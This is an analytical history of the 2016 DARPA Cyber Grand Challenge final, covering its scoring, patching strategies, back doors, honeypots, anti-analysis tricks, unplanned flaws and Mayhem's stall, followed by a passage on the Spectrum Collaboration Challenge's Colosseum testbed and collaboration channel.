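| Attack first, then patch | 271,506 | first |
| Do nothing at all | 255,678 | third |

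For the machine that never patched, the calculation assumes that once a proof had been launched at any team's copy of a service, the same proof would have hit Mechanical Phish in that round and every later one. This assumption is harsh because real attackers sometimes stop or fail. For the machine that patched after attacking, the builders reused the availability scores their patches had received. Davidson's table gives some independent support: adding back the 12,146 points that Mechanical Phish lost through defence gives 266,598, within 500 points of the builders' figure for never patching.

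The claim that Mechanical Phish would have placed first is less certain. Its recalculated score beats Mayhem's by 1,464 points, or about half a percent, and the contest's measurements were not much more precise than that. All seven machines should have received the same availability score in a service's first round, when they had to run the identical original program, but Team Shellphish found that the averages ranged from 0.9985 for Jima down to 0.9824 for Mechanical Phish. Correcting for this bad luck might strengthen the claim, but the spread also shows how much noise there was in the numbers the machines used to judge their patches.

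The builders' figure for the score of a machine that did nothing is 255,678, a little below fuzyll's 258,500, which counts a service as broken only in rounds when a proof succeeded. Either score would put the idle machine in third place.

Both estimates may miss rivals' proofs that worked on the original program but on nobody's patched version. Those proofs would have hurt an idle machine, but the record would not show them succeeding. fuzyll raised the problem but did not have time to relaunch all the old proofs. Team Shellphish answers that Mayhem left most of its services unpatched, so there would usually have been a target on which such proofs worked.

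The score table supports that answer because Mayhem really was idle for part of the same contest, against the same rivals. In each of the 24 rounds from 71 to 94, its score exactly matched fuzyll's estimate for an idle machine. In round 95 its score was 100 points below the estimate.

A second weakness is that neither calculation adds the points rivals would have gained because an unpatched machine is easy to attack. Each rival that broke one more copy would have gained up to 33 points per service per round, and the builders' idle machine beat the real Mechanical Phish by only 1,226 points.

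fuzyll's figures also help to separate a bad policy from bad patches. They imply that an idle machine would have had 259 broken rounds, or about 3.2 for each of the 82 services. This is above the break-even number of two. A machine with perfect patches, installed on every service before the first attack, would have paid 82 × 200 = 16,400 points to avoid up to 25,900 points of losses. So patching everything could have beaten never patching, provided that availability stayed above roughly 96 percent on average. With nearly a quarter of its patches withdrawn, Mechanical Phish was nowhere near that.

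The organisers, Price and colleagues, suggest that launching the challenge authors' own attacks in the final, as the qualifier had done, might have given the machines more reason to defend and shown their patching better. fuzyll thinks the design was sound and that doing nothing scored well because the machines were so incomplete. On that view, patching would become worthwhile as machines found more flaws and p rose.

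### A game-theoretic answer

All the calculations so far treat the chance of an attack as given, but it depends on what rivals know, and rivals can learn from a machine's own moves. Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2017), three of whom had worked on Mechanical Phish, modeled this problem mathematically in *How Shall We Play a Game?*

The model has two players and one flaw. In each round a player either knows of the flaw or does not, and cannot see whether the other knows. A player who does not know can only carry on. A player who knows has three choices:

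- attack
- patch, which in this model is the same as disclosing the flaw, because a published patch shows everyone where it is
- stockpile, meaning keep the flaw secret for later

Attacking can reveal the flaw, since the victim may capture the exploit and send it back, which the paper calls a ricochet. Patching can reveal it too, since the other player can study the patch and build an exploit from it after some number of rounds. Each player therefore has five parameters: the chance of discovering the flaw in a given round, the chance of capturing an exploit and sending it back, the speed of patching, the time needed to turn a patch into an exploit, and the value of a successful attack.

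The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Hidden information normally makes this intractable, because each player has to reason about what the other believes about what the first believes, without end. The paper avoids this by assuming that both players know all the parameters. Each can then calculate the probability that the other has found the flaw, and the model updates that probability every round. The problem is easier still after disclosure, because the player who did not disclose does best to attack as soon as possible and keep attacking until the other has finished patching.

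Earlier models allowed each player a single move and concluded that at least one player should always attack. Bao and colleagues give two invented cases in which this fails. In one, the first player is more exposed to attack and faces an opponent who returns 90 percent of exploits, but patches faster. Its best strategy is to disclose, patch, and then attack two rounds later while the opponent is still vulnerable. In the other, both players do best to patch without attacking at all. If exploits can't be returned in this second case, both players attack until the end, and if one player patches more slowly, the other attacks. Bao and colleagues also found that players are more aggressive in short games, because there are fewer future rounds in which an opponent can return an exploit.

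To test the model on real data, Bao and colleagues replayed the final with a modified "Strategic-Shellphish", treating each service as a separate game and all six rivals as one opponent. In the first replay, they estimated the parameters from the first 80 rounds and applied the strategy to the rest. The score across the 11 services in play rose from about 38,599 to 40,733, with gains on five services and no losses on the others. In the second replay, they estimated the parameters from the first 15 rounds, and the score for the whole final rose from 254,452 to 268,543, which would have earned second place. Part of the improvement came from withdrawing patches once their effect on the score was known.

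This is only 1,478 points more than Team Shellphish's estimate for never patching, and about 3,000 less than its estimate for patching after an attack. These gaps are rough because the calculations use different assumptions, but most of the model's gain over the real Mechanical Phish could have come simply from patching less. The replay also departs from the theory. Because the final was not zero-sum, the authors computed the equilibrium by concentrating on the current round, and it is unclear how much of the look-ahead across rounds remained.

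The replay keeps every rival's actions as they were in 2016. In a live match, if Mechanical Phish had patched less, its rivals would have had more successful attacks and better information about which of their proofs worked. If it had held back its exploits, they would have had fewer to capture. A Nash equilibrium is supposed to hold up when the opponent responds, which a replay with fixed opponents cannot test. Bao and colleagues also leave out deception. They assume that players know each other's skill, though they note that a player could appear weak by never attacking anyone.

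## Copying, reusing and deceiving rivals

Bao and colleagues modelled how attacks and patches reveal information, and the rules of the 2016 final allowed both kinds of leak. A machine could download its rivals' patched programs and network filters, as well as the traffic to its own server, which included every attack on it. According to Team Shellphish, it could also see every competitor's total score for the round and whether its own proofs had succeeded.

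A competing system could not see which flaws a rival had found but not yet used. It also could not see how well a rival's patch worked, because DARPA reported a patch's speed and function only to its owner, and the system could infer little about any one service from a total score covering about 15.

DARPA published the patches to stop teams from relying on obscurity. Obscurity had worked very well in the qualifier, where attacks targeted only the original programs. One of Shellphish's tools for that round added unused space between the pieces of data a program kept in memory. The flaw remained, but an attack that relied on the original layout would fail. In the final, a rival could download the patched program, see the new layout and adjust its attack.

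### Adopting a rival's patch

A machine could also submit a rival's patch as its own. If a rival submitted a patch in round 20, other machines could download it in round 21. A copier could submit it that same round, go offline for round 22 and be running it in round 23, one round after its author. The copier went offline for a round like everybody else, so it saved only the work of making a patch, and it was running an opponent's program without having seen how well it performed.

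Some teams complained about this kind of free-riding early in the project. They responded by putting a back door in their patches, a hidden way into the program that only its author could use, so that the author could attack any team that copied the patch. Price and colleagues write that the organisers had expected this, and interviews after the final showed that several teams had done it.

Mechanical Phish put a back door into every patched program it fielded. Because the back door was a real flaw in its own services, the system protected it with a question. Anyone who sent the right opening bytes received one of about half a million possible questions and had ten seconds to answer. Shellphish had worked out all the answers in advance, while a rival would have needed roughly four billion guesses to exploit the back door.

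The back doors were used but never earned a point, because no machine ever redeployed a program containing one. A machine could copy patches only if its builders had written the code to do so, and a team that never wrote that code may have been deterred by the risk of back doors or may simply have been short of time. Any deterrence probably happened months earlier, among builders who could guess that their rivals were planting the same traps. Unaltered copies should be easy to find, because the raw data, as fuzyll describes it, includes the replacement files from each round, and a copy would appear as the same file under two teams' names.

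### Finding the flaw behind a patch

When a patch repairs a particular flaw, comparing the patched program with the original can reveal the flaw, because the changes cluster around it. Mechanical Phish's patches were general protections that it applied to every program, whether or not it had found a flaw. Shellphish had also planned targeted repairs, but lacked the people to finish them and was afraid of replacing services too often. Its main patching method also disassembled and reassembled the whole program, which moved code around. A rival comparing the two versions would have found differences everywhere and learned nothing about the flaw. Bao and colleagues' assumption that patching discloses the flaw does not hold for patches like these.

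The organisers set the performance penalties partly to encourage targeted repairs. The teams got around the penalties by making the rest of the program faster. Most of the contest's programs had been compiled without optimisation, and Team Shellphish reports that after its own optimisation the patches often added no overall overhead.

A simpler use for rivals' patches was as test targets. According to *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017), Mechanical Phish checked its exploits against different versions of a service before submitting them, to see whether an opponent had already fixed the flaw. Each proof targeted one rival's copy of the service, so a machine could tailor its attacks to each rival.

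To make this harder, some builders added code that interfered with analysis. Mechanical Phish's patched files were slightly malformed, so they ran normally in the contest but common analysis tools could not open them. They also contained code that multiplied the number of paths an analyser had to consider, and an instruction that made a widely used emulator (a program that imitates another computer) hang. Some of the code imitated a leak of protected data or an easy back door, to trick rivals into building proofs that could not work. Xandra also used anti-analysis techniques, according to Davidson.

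The only documented harm from these obstacles was to DARPA's own visualisation system. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues recall that it froze during the final when it tried to display an attack on one of Mechanical Phish's patched programs. Nobody has shown that the obstacles changed a score.

Tricks that crash or clog analysis tools may have had more effect before the match than during it. Shellphish found such tricks so easy to build that it considered rivals' patched programs too dangerous to study in depth. Its machine gave them only a quick pass, to correct memory addresses where a rival had merely moved things around, and did its heavy analysis on the original programs. The team wrote that it knew of no competitor that did otherwise.

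Davidson's diagram of Xandra shows rivals' patched programs going into the same search for crashes as the originals. His slides also mention separating trusted from untrusted workers, presumably to keep a hostile program from damaging the rest of the system.

This inspection led to few successful attacks. Price and colleagues found no evidence that any team exploited a flaw that another team's patch had accidentally introduced, and by Davidson's count rivals got past Xandra's defences only once. Several machines did, however, find a flaw that a rival had deliberately put in a patched program.

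### The honeypot

A honeypot is a decoy that draws attackers away from real targets. In *Effects of a Honeypot on the Cyber Grand Challenge Final Event*, Thompson (2018) studied one that a single team included in most of its patched services through much of the final. The honeypot was a simple buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes more input into a block of memory than the block can hold. Such overflows are among the easiest flaws to find and exploit.

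The patched program first checked what kind of computer it was running on. Price and colleagues explain that it used a processor-identification instruction, which behaved differently on the contest's hardware than in common analysis tools. The program avoided the flawed code on the contest's hardware but ran it elsewhere. A rival that analysed the program on its own computers could therefore find the overflow and submit a proof that worked there but could never work in the match.

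Thompson, who had also worked on the organisers' forensic checks of the machines' submissions, found that some competitors abandoned proofs that worked and attacked the honeypot instead. Price and colleagues, including Thompson, say that several teams submitted proofs attacking the honeypot, and they call it an effective countermeasure.

The logic that steered the program towards or away from the overflow also appears to have contained a separate mistake that crashed the service. Thompson found that this happened many times and lowered the availability score of the program's own team.

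Neither finding shows whether the honeypot gained or lost points overall. Under the scoring formula, diverting an attack gained points in a round only if no other rival was breaking the same copy, and the gain was 100 points if the owner was not attacking anybody itself. Often another rival was breaking the same copy. Team Shellphish's tables add up to 1,692 captured flags in 796 broken rounds, an average of about two successful rivals per broken round if each flag stands for one attacker's success in one round.

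The crashes could also lose the owner points on services that nobody was attacking. Suppose they lowered availability by 5 percent on 60 services for 15 rounds each. The owner would lose 10 points per service per round, or 9,000 in all. To earn that back, the honeypot would have had to prevent 90 broken rounds, but rivals broke Xandra's services in only 61 rounds all day. The crash figures are invented, but they show how a small fault across most of a machine's services could lose more points than a working honeypot saved.

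### Reusing an attack seen on the network

A machine could not replay a captured attack, because the protected data kept changing and a proof that took over a program had to produce values it had just agreed on with the referees. The machine had to find the flaw from the recorded input, then build its own proof.

The usual tool for this was a fuzzer, a program that makes many small changes to known inputs, runs the results and keeps any that reach new parts of the target. Team Shellphish says all seven machines used American Fuzzy Lop. Captured traffic gave it good starting inputs, since the referees' tests exercised a service thoroughly and an attack went directly to the flaw. Mechanical Phish and Xandra both fed traffic to their fuzzers. Xandra could also turn crashes into repairs, so in principle an attack on it could supply both a patch and a counterattack. Nguyen-Tuong (2018), in *Xandra*,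 calls this interplay between offence and defence synergistic.

A stolen proof could halve the attacker's score. If a machine broke all six rivals' copies but one rival used the same attack against it, it would earn 200 points instead of 400, the same as if it had attacked nobody. If it had broken only three rivals' copies in that case, it would have earned 150.

The delays in the rules gave machines a safe way to attack. If a machine submitted a proof in round 20, the referees launched it in round 21, and a victim could land a stolen version in round 22 at the earliest. If the attacker submitted a patch in round 21, its service would be offline in round 22, when nobody could attack it, and the patched version would be running from round 23. The attacker would lose its whole score for round 22. Mechanical Phish's rule of attacking first and patching one round later had this effect.

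Shellphish's builders considered holding exploits back, but the only reason they saw to do so was that rivals might steal them. Their machine could not reliably tell whether a rival already had an exploit for the same service, so they chose to attack as early and as often as possible, a policy they named "Total War".

Theft seems to have been rarer than they feared. The next table uses Team Shellphish's counts to compare the number of services on which each machine was successfully attacked at least once with the number on which it successfully attacked a rival at least once.

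| Machine | Services on which rivals' attacks succeeded against it | Services on which its own attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Jima | 18 | 2 |
| Crspy | 17 | 6 |
| Galactica | 16 | 9 |
| Mayhem | 16 | 11 |
| Rubeus | 15 | 6 |
| Xandra | 14 | 4 |
| Mechanical Phish | 12 | 15 |

Jima received working attacks on 18 services but broke only two itself. In 108 cases, one of the seven machines received a working attack on a service, and in at least 58 of those the machine never landed its own attack on that service. Rivals' patches explain some of this, but Mayhem's services were mostly unpatched, so a reused attack would usually have worked against Mayhem.

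The remaining cases could be reuse or coincidence. The right-hand column adds up to 53 successes on 20 services, so on average two or three machines broke each of those services. Seven machines running the same fuzzer on the same programs would probably find many of the same flaws independently. Price and colleagues describe several tactics they noticed in the final, but they mention no attack that a victim sent back. Mechanical Phish could hardly have reused many attacks, because a scheduling bug stopped it from analysing traffic after the first 15 rounds.

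The traffic also contained many useless attacks. Launching a proof carried no penalty, so a few teams sent generic ones whenever they had no real attack. One team's generic proofs guessed at the protected data, and one guess was right, though each launch had roughly a one-in-a-million chance. Price and colleagues point out that useless attacks take up a rival's analysis time and can hide the real ones, but they do not show that any machine missed an attack for this reason.

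One team went further and added an endless loop to its proofs. The loop ran after the proof had scored, using up processor time on the victim's server and slowing the victim's other services. The organisers had capped the number of launches to prevent flooding, but they had not anticipated this way around the cap and did not measure the loop's effect on scores. In principle, a machine that withdrew patches whenever availability fell, as Mechanical Phish did, might also have responded to the slowdown by reopening its own flaws.

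A captured attack could also help a machine defend itself. Dailydave's *DARPA CGC Recap* (2017), a post on a security mailing list, describes an exchange in which the defending team's network filter stopped an exploit by blocking traffic that contained part of the protected data's address. The whole exchange took less time than very good human attackers would have needed to land the first attack. The filter was crude, and Price and colleagues say the few filters in the final all worked in about this way. Its builders had presumably written the rule beforehand and left the machine to decide when to use it.

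### How much the machines reacted to each other

Several of these tactics were fixed in advance and did not depend on what rivals did. They include the back doors and obstacles to analysis in Mechanical Phish's patches, Total War, and the policy of patching everything, which Shoshitaishvili and colleagues say the team chose a few hours before the start.

When the rivals switched to the honeypot, they were reacting to a program that an opponent had submitted during the match, but they reacted poorly. DARPA told every machine whether its proofs had worked, so a machine that kept track could have gone back to its old proof after one failed round. The team with the random guesses made a similar mistake at least twice, when its machine replaced a successful proof with a guess that failed. The honeypot's owner did no better, leaving it in place through much of the final while the owner's services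 kept crashing.

If a machine patched a service in response to an attack, its rivals could download the patch while the service was offline and have a new attack ready for the first round in which the patch ran. The first machine could then patch again, and the cycle could repeat every two rounds. Services stayed in play for about 17 rounds on average, long enough for seven or eight cycles.

The scoring made this a losing strategy for the defender. If a rival broke each new patch immediately, a machine that patched after every successful attack would earn 100 points in one round and nothing in the next, an average of 50. If it left the broken service alone, it would earn 100 every round. The organisers had set the offline round partly to discourage frequent replacement, and in interviews after the final some teams said that it had led them to avoid replacing a program more than once.

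## Unplanned flaws, missed flaws and breakdowns

The organisers planted 109 flaws in the 82 services of the final. The machines broke 20 services, and in half of those the successful attack was not the one the service's author had intended. Thompson and Vidas, two of the contest's staff, reported in their 2018 talk *CGC Monitor* that six of the 20 fell to flaws the services' authors did not know about. One of these flaws, in library code shared by two services, let attackers into both. In four more services, the machines used the planted flaw in a way the author had not foreseen.

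### Flaws nobody planted

Establishing this took some work, because a successful proof did not show which flaw it had used. The mistake behind a crash or a leak could have occurred much earlier in the program's run. Thompson replayed the proofs in a simulated computer that an analyst could run backwards. The simulator saved checkpoints throughout the run. To go back, it returned to an earlier checkpoint and ran forward to the last point of interest. An analyst could start from a corrupted register, find the instruction that had last changed it, and repeat the step until they reached the mistake.

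Press reports credited different machines with finding an unplanned flaw. TechBeacon (2016) credited Xandra with finding a bug that the designers did not know about. MIT Technology Review's *Pentagon Bot Battle Shows How Computers Can Fix Their Own Flaws* credited Jima with finding and fixing one. Both could be right, since six services had unplanned flaws. Neither article names the service or reports how long the machine took. By Team Shellphish's counts, Xandra landed attacks on only four services and Jima on two, so if either machine proved an unplanned flaw, it was in one of those few services.

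The claim that Jima fixed its flaw is harder to check. Thompson (2018) found in *Reverse Engineering in Reverse* that the machines relied mainly on generic defences and did not repair the specific flaws they exploited.

The Christian Science Monitor's *With the drama but not the bruises, hacking becomes a spectator sport* reports that the crowd "went wild" when the machines found flaws unknown to the judges. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because a fuzzer keeps any input that crashes a program, whether or not the author planted the flaw. Thompson and Vidas pointed out that a machine can exploit a bug without understanding it. Ordinary analysis tools also find unplanned bugs in the contest's programs. Maroneze (2019), in *Finding unexpected bugs in the DARPA CGC corpus*, ran one such tool, Frama-C, on a Linux version of them, with over 240 programs and five million lines of code.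 A machine working alone could have found the same flaws, so this surprise came from the programs and did not depend on the machines competing against each other.

### One flaw, round by round

The archive shows how fast the machines exploited and defended individual services. One service, OTPSim, simulated a one-time passcode generator. Its flaw was a buffer over-read, the same type as Heartbleed. This table summarises the successful attacks in Lunge Technology's log.

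| Round | Machines whose attacks succeeded | Machines whose copies they broke |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | Galactica, Xandra | all seven |
| 24 | Galactica, Xandra, Mayhem | Jima, Rubeus, Crspy, Mayhem |
| 25 | Galactica, Xandra, Mayhem | Crspy, Mayhem |
| 26 | Galactica, Xandra, Mayhem | Crspy, Mayhem, Rubeus |
| 27 | Galactica, Xandra | Mayhem, Rubeus |
| 28–31 | Galactica, Xandra, Mechanical Phish | Mayhem, Rubeus, Xandra |
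| 32 | Galactica, Xandra, Mechanical Phish, Crspy | Mayhem, Rubeus, Xandra |

Galactica and Xandra each broke all six rivals in the first round of attacks. One round later, attacks on Galactica, Xandra and Mechanical Phish were failing against defences, though some may have failed only because a service was offline while its patch waited to start. Four rounds after the first attack, about 20 minutes at the contest's normal pace, Mayhem was the only machine running an undefended copy.

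Mayhem's own proof first worked in round 24, the earliest round in which it could have reused an attack from round 23. It is unclear from the log whether it did. According to Thompson and Vidas, all the machines that broke a given service used the same bug in the same way, which is consistent with both reuse and independent discovery.

Mayhem had a working proof but left its own copy vulnerable through at least round 33. It lost at least 100 points a round for 11 rounds. Submitting a good patch in round 23 would have meant losing about 400 in all, including what its own attacks would have earned during the offline round. The team's leader, Alex Rebert, said in Vamosi's podcast *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* that Mayhem's policy was to estimate from the state of the game whether rivals had an exploit or would soon have one. If it found a bug within seconds, for example, it assumed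 that others would too. On OTPSim, either this estimate was wrong or Mayhem had no usable patch.

The log records rivals succeeding "through defenses" against Xandra on this service in every round from 28 to 33, whereas Davidson counted only one such round, on one service. Xandra may have restored the original program by then, which could explain the difference if the log counts a restored original as a defence, but on its face Davidson's count is too low.

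### Services modelled on famous flaws

Six of the planted flaws copied real ones that had caused damage on the internet. MIT Technology Review reported that the machines together fixed five of them, including Heartbleed and the flaw behind the Morris worm of 1988. *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (Zurier, 2016) reports that the machines took minutes to patch and prove two of the flaws. Six of the seven machines patched the flaw used by SQL Slammer, a worm that infected 75,000 systems in under ten minutes in 2003, and six proved that flaw. Six also patched Heartbleed, but only one proved it.

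The two Heartbleed figures measure different abilities. A machine that fielded general protections on nearly every service, as Mechanical Phish did on 78 of 82, would have patched Heartbleed whether or not it had found anything. That protection would have been useful on a real server, but DARPA also wanted machines that would find such flaws sooner, and the one machine with a proof is better evidence of that ability than the six with patches. SQL Slammer is a stronger result because six machines showed they could exploit the flaw. The copies were easier targets than the originals because, as the U.S. Department of Defense acknowledged, the contest used a simplified version of everyday code.

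The hardest of the copies was CrackAddr, based on a flaw in the mail program Sendmail. Detecting flaws of this type automatically had been an open problem for about a decade. Kerner's *DARPA's Machine Challenge Solves CrackAddr Puzzle* credited the contest's winner with helping to solve it, but TechBeacon reported that only Mechanical Phish found the flaw.

### The services that nobody broke

The participants' paper *Rise of the HaCRS* puts the machines' successes at 20 of 82 programs in its introduction and 20 of 87 vulnerable challenges in a later passage. The archive and the organisers both give 82, so 87 is probably a mistake.

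The machines broke 20 of the 82 services, but they exploited a smaller share of the planted flaws. If six of the 20 services were broken through unplanned flaws, at most 14 were broken through planted ones. The machines that broke a given service all used the same bug, so they exploited about 14 of the 109 planted flaws, or 13 percent.

Most of the flaws they did exploit were simple. Chris Eagle, who helped design the scoring, wrote that the majority were stack overflows, in a message quoted in *Re: DARPA CGC Recap* (Stortz, 2017). The stack is the part of memory where a program keeps its short-term data, including the address of the code to run next. Input that overflows a buffer there can overwrite that address directly. In one such service, Lunge Technology's *CROMU 00094*, the developer rated the flaw easy to find, prove and patch, and Rubeus was breaking rivals' copies by round 3.

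The heap, where programs keep longer-lived data, is harder to exploit, because an attacker has to know how the program arranges it. Every service managed its heap with custom code that the machines had never seen. In Eagle's opinion, only one proof in the final legitimately succeeded in corrupting the heap.

Finding a flaw was often easier than proving it. In Lunge Technology's *CROMU 00097*, another over-read, the author rated finding and patching easy but proving medium. An attacker first had to complete part of a handshake, an opening exchange of messages, so that the service would move protected data to where the flaw could leak it. Some of the 62 unbroken services may therefore have had flaws that a machine had found but could not use. Rebert said Mayhem sent rivals crashing inputs that it could not turn into exploits, to try to make them waste time on patches.

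Other services required a machine to work out what the program was for. Joe Rogers, who wrote a service that simulated network routing, said the first challenge was to understand several layers of network protocol well enough to send valid packets. The flaw lay past that step, in how the router handled entries in its queue. A fuzzer that changes its inputs at random will produce mostly invalid packets, which the program will reject before they get near the flaw.

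Shoshitaishvili and colleagues tested this explanation after the contest by adding people to a modified Mechanical Phish. When the automatic search got stuck, the system requested new inputs for the program from people, including untrained workers hired online. On 85 programs, the automatic version found 36 bugs and the version with untrained helpers found 56. This suggests that the machines lacked an ordinary understanding of what a program does more than they lacked expert hacking technique.

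Time also limited the machines. In the qualifier they crashed about 70 percent of the programs, but they had 24 hours. In the final a service lasted about an hour and a half, and a crash alone earned no points.

### Mayhem's stall

Mayhem's builders discovered its fault from the network traffic that DARPA passed to them during the final. Their machine normally sent something to every service, if only a fake attack to confuse rivals, and the traffic showed that it had stopped. They asked DARPA to reboot it, and the referees paused the game to investigate. Walker, the program manager, explained in the podcast that full autonomy sometimes means that systems fail. The rules allowed a recovery only if the hardware or the contest's own software had failed, he said, and neither had.

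Mayhem's builders never found the cause, because they had kept few logs of a one-time event. Officials told them that Mayhem was submitting moves for rounds that had already ended, which the referees' system rejected. The builders suspected that it was receiving data faster than it could process it, so its backlog kept growing, perhaps because of a failing disk. One of them noted that they had never tested the machine in a game that long. Near the end Mayhem seemed to recover, possibly only because one service stayed in play long enough for a move about ten rounds late to count.

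TechBeacon suggested that Mayhem might have gone silent because it had judged patching and attacking too risky. The builders' account and the referees' investigation both contradict this.

fuzyll put the stall at the last 30 or so rounds, but Mayhem's scoring advantage ended earlier. Round 37 was the last in which it outscored fuzyll's estimate for an idle machine. The table splits the final at that point, using fuzyll's round-by-round scores.

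| Machine | Rounds 0–37 | Rounds 38–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 110,327 | 159,715 |
| Xandra | 101,498 | 160,538 |
| Mechanical Phish | 101,477 | 152,975 |
| Idle machine (estimate) | 98,400 | 160,100 |
| Rubeus | 94,084 | 157,675 |
| Crspy | 91,799 | 144,449 |
| Galactica | 90,963 | 156,571 |
| Jima | 89,445 | 156,992 |

Mayhem built its lead in the first 38 rounds, when an idle machine would have had an average of 3.7 services broken per round. Over the last 58 rounds that average fell to 2.1, so there was less to defend against. Mayhem was stalled for about half of those 58 rounds but still came second of the seven machines over that period, close behind Xandra. Rebert attributed the win partly to the scoring system and to how few exploits were in play while Mayhem was down.

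A contest score is a poor guide to what happened between the machines. Mayhem's total for the later rounds would look like good play to anyone without the record of its moves. If rivals had been breaking most services, Mayhem would probably have lost first place because of the same fault, even though it would have behaved the same way.

### Checking the moves and the scores

Every patch, filter and proof in the final was an unknown program that the referees had to run on their own computers. The builders included some of the best hackers in the world, and the prize pool was up to $6.75 million (Thompson and Vidas 2018, abstract). A team could have hidden an attack on the referees' system inside a submission, for example to change its own score.

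The referees launched every attack themselves and also relied on the CGC Monitor, which ran the submissions during the game in a simulated copy of the whole contest system on 32 servers. It watched the simulated operating system for signs of a takeover, such as changes to user privileges or to the tables that control access to memory, or the execution of code that had no reason to run. The monitoring code sat outside the simulated computers, where a submission could not easily reach it. The monitor found no attempt at tampering.

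The reported checks covered attacks on the operating system, which left room for legal but unfriendly tactics. For example, one team added endless loops to its proofs to slow down its rivals' servers, and it isn't clear that any of the checks would have caught this.

The conflicting results that delayed the decision on third place came from a bug in the checking system, but the referees had to trace them because Mechanical Phish led Rubeus by only 2,693 points. A proof by one machine against the other could change the gap by 133 points in a round (the victim lost 100 and the attacker gained 33), and by more if the victim was also breaking other machines' copies of the same service. Misjudging such proofs on two services for 11 rounds each could have changed which machine finished third.

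Outsiders cannot fully repeat the check. Stortz pointed out in 2017 that DARPA had not released the scoring code or the version of the operating system's kernel used in the final. Outsiders can count successful proofs from the archive, but they cannot measure how much a patch slowed a service.

### Mayhem against human teams

The DEF CON contest did not suit Mayhem, which finished last of 15. Walker had thought that automation could have an advantage in the first few minutes. But according to ForAllSecure's *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, the contest had about a dozen programs or fewer, all very hard, while DARPA's final had 82 of mixed difficulty, so speed and the ability to work on many programs at once counted for less. DARPA also feared that flaws in its own contest system might leak, so the DEF CON organisers had to build a separate one that was supposed to accept the same commands.

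Shoshitaishvili and colleagues concluded that, against human teams, the machines could not easily work out the logic of some programs but did surprisingly well when people suggested inputs. This led to their experiment with untrained helpers. In Communications of the ACM, Walker compared the final to the first all-machine chess tournament in 1970, which let computers play each other long before they could compete with the best human players.

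## The Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, 2016–2019

Mayhem won the cyber final despite doing nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds, and its inactivity did not hurt its rivals. In the 2019 championship of the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, a radio network that went silent would have lowered the score of every other network in the match to its own. Teams therefore had to build machines that tracked how their rivals were doing and sometimes made room for them.

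### Five networks in one band

In each championship match, five networks of ten radios each shared the same band. One scenario, Alleys of Austin, modelled five squads of soldiers sharing 20 megahertz in downtown Austin, Texas. *Colosseum: Large-Scale Wireless Experimentation* (Bonati, Johari and colleagues, 2021) describes each squad as nine people on foot with a drone circling above. The radios had to carry voice traffic for the first five minutes, video and files as well for the next five, and much more video and file traffic for the last five.

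In the wildfire scenario, traffic to the firefighting aircraft had priority. In the shopping area scenario, demand surged at one store after another. In the "trash compactor" scenario, the band shrank from 20 megahertz to 10 and then to 5.

A traffic generator handed packets of data to each radio, which had to send them to another radio in its own network. The receiving radio passed them back to the generator, which counted them. Each stream of packets, called a flow, came with requirements such as a minimum rate and a maximum delay. Harder flows were usually worth more points, according to *Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (2020), the final report of Embedded Intelligence Research, the company behind the team Zylinium. When there was not enough spectrum for every flow, a network had to choose which ones to give up.

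Each network started a match without information about its rivals' signal designs, protocols or strategies, according to *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing*, a talk by Shea, co-lead of GatorWings. A network could try to infer these during play. It also had no access to the official score, so it had to estimate its own and rely on rivals' reports for theirs. The engineers had more information than their networks because they received the logs of practice matches every four to six weeks.

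### Colosseum

The radios sat in a 30-by-20-foot server room at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in Laurel, Maryland, and never transmitted into open air. The room held 21 racks of equipment (Coleman, McKeever and colleagues, 2019, *Overview of the Colosseum*). Each of the 128 radios that competitors could program had a server and a graphics processor attached. Teams uploaded their software over the internet and could test it at any hour, within a weekly allowance of tokens.

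A second set of 128 radios belonged to the emulator, the part of Colosseum that stood in for the landscape. These radios picked up each competitor's signal and turned it into numbers. The emulator then computed what every receiver would have heard:

y_j = Σ_i (h_ij ∗ x_i)

Here x_i is the signal that antenna i sends, and h_ij lists the delays and losses on the path from antenna i to antenna j. The asterisk means that the emulator applies those delays and losses to the signal, and y_j is the sum of the resulting signals that antenna j receives. The 128 programmable radios had two antennas each, so the emulator had to compute 256 × 256, or 65,536, paths at once.

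The emulator needed no separate rule for interference because it added together signals on the same frequency. Bonati and colleagues note that the scenarios used only four non-zero entries for each path, so a receiver picked up at most four echoes of a signal, while a real street could produce many more.

The signal paths changed as the radios moved. Scenario designers started from a three-dimensional model of the place and the motion of every radio, and software turned these into terabytes of data that Colosseum played back during the match. DARPA released more than 100 scenarios over the three years. A team could rerun the same scenario and change only its own software, which is nearly impossible with radios outdoors.

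### The collaboration channel

One radio in each network served as its gateway and was wired to the other teams' gateways. Coleman and colleagues say this wired connection represented the fibre-optic cables between mobile phone towers. Because the messages travelled by wire, they took up none of the contested band and interference could not destroy them. Stojadinovic, de Figueiredo and colleagues write in *SC2 CIL* that every network received every message, and that the teams and DARPA developed the message format together during the contest.

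The rules required each network to announce the times and frequencies it was about to use. It could also announce the location and power of each transmitter, which let rivals work out whether they were far enough away to use the same frequency safely. According to Jameel and colleagues, rivals did report their positions and power.

Networks also reported estimates of their own scores. Shea says that the organisers made some checks on the accuracy of reported scores and spectrum use, but a network whose score was above the ensemble threshold did not have to report its true score. Rivals needed to know when a network was below the threshold, because everyone's reward depended on it. Above the threshold, an honest score would mostly have helped rivals to beat that network. A later section covers how far teams used this freedom.

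Nobody measured how much the channel helped in the contest itself, because Colosseum offered no way to run the same match without it.

### Incumbents and jammers

Some matches included radios that DARPA controlled. *Incumbent Radio Systems in the DARPA SC2 Test Bed* (Yim, McKeever and Barcklow, 2019) describes two kinds that the competitors had to protect and one that attacked the competitors.

The first was a passive receiver, modelled on a satellite ground station. It announced its frequencies on the collaboration channel and measured the total power arriving there from all the networks. Several transmitters could therefore break the limit together even if none would have alone. To make violations harder to end than to avoid, the scorekeeper then deducted points until the interference fell below a stricter limit and stayed there for a set time. Regular reports of the interference level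 gave the networks some warning.

The second was a radar. DARPA had in mind the real interference that Wi-Fi devices caused to airport weather radars when the devices began using the 5-gigahertz band. The contest's radar transmitted in an unannounced repeating pattern, and interference counted against the networks only while the radar was transmitting. A network that learned the pattern could send its own data in the gaps.

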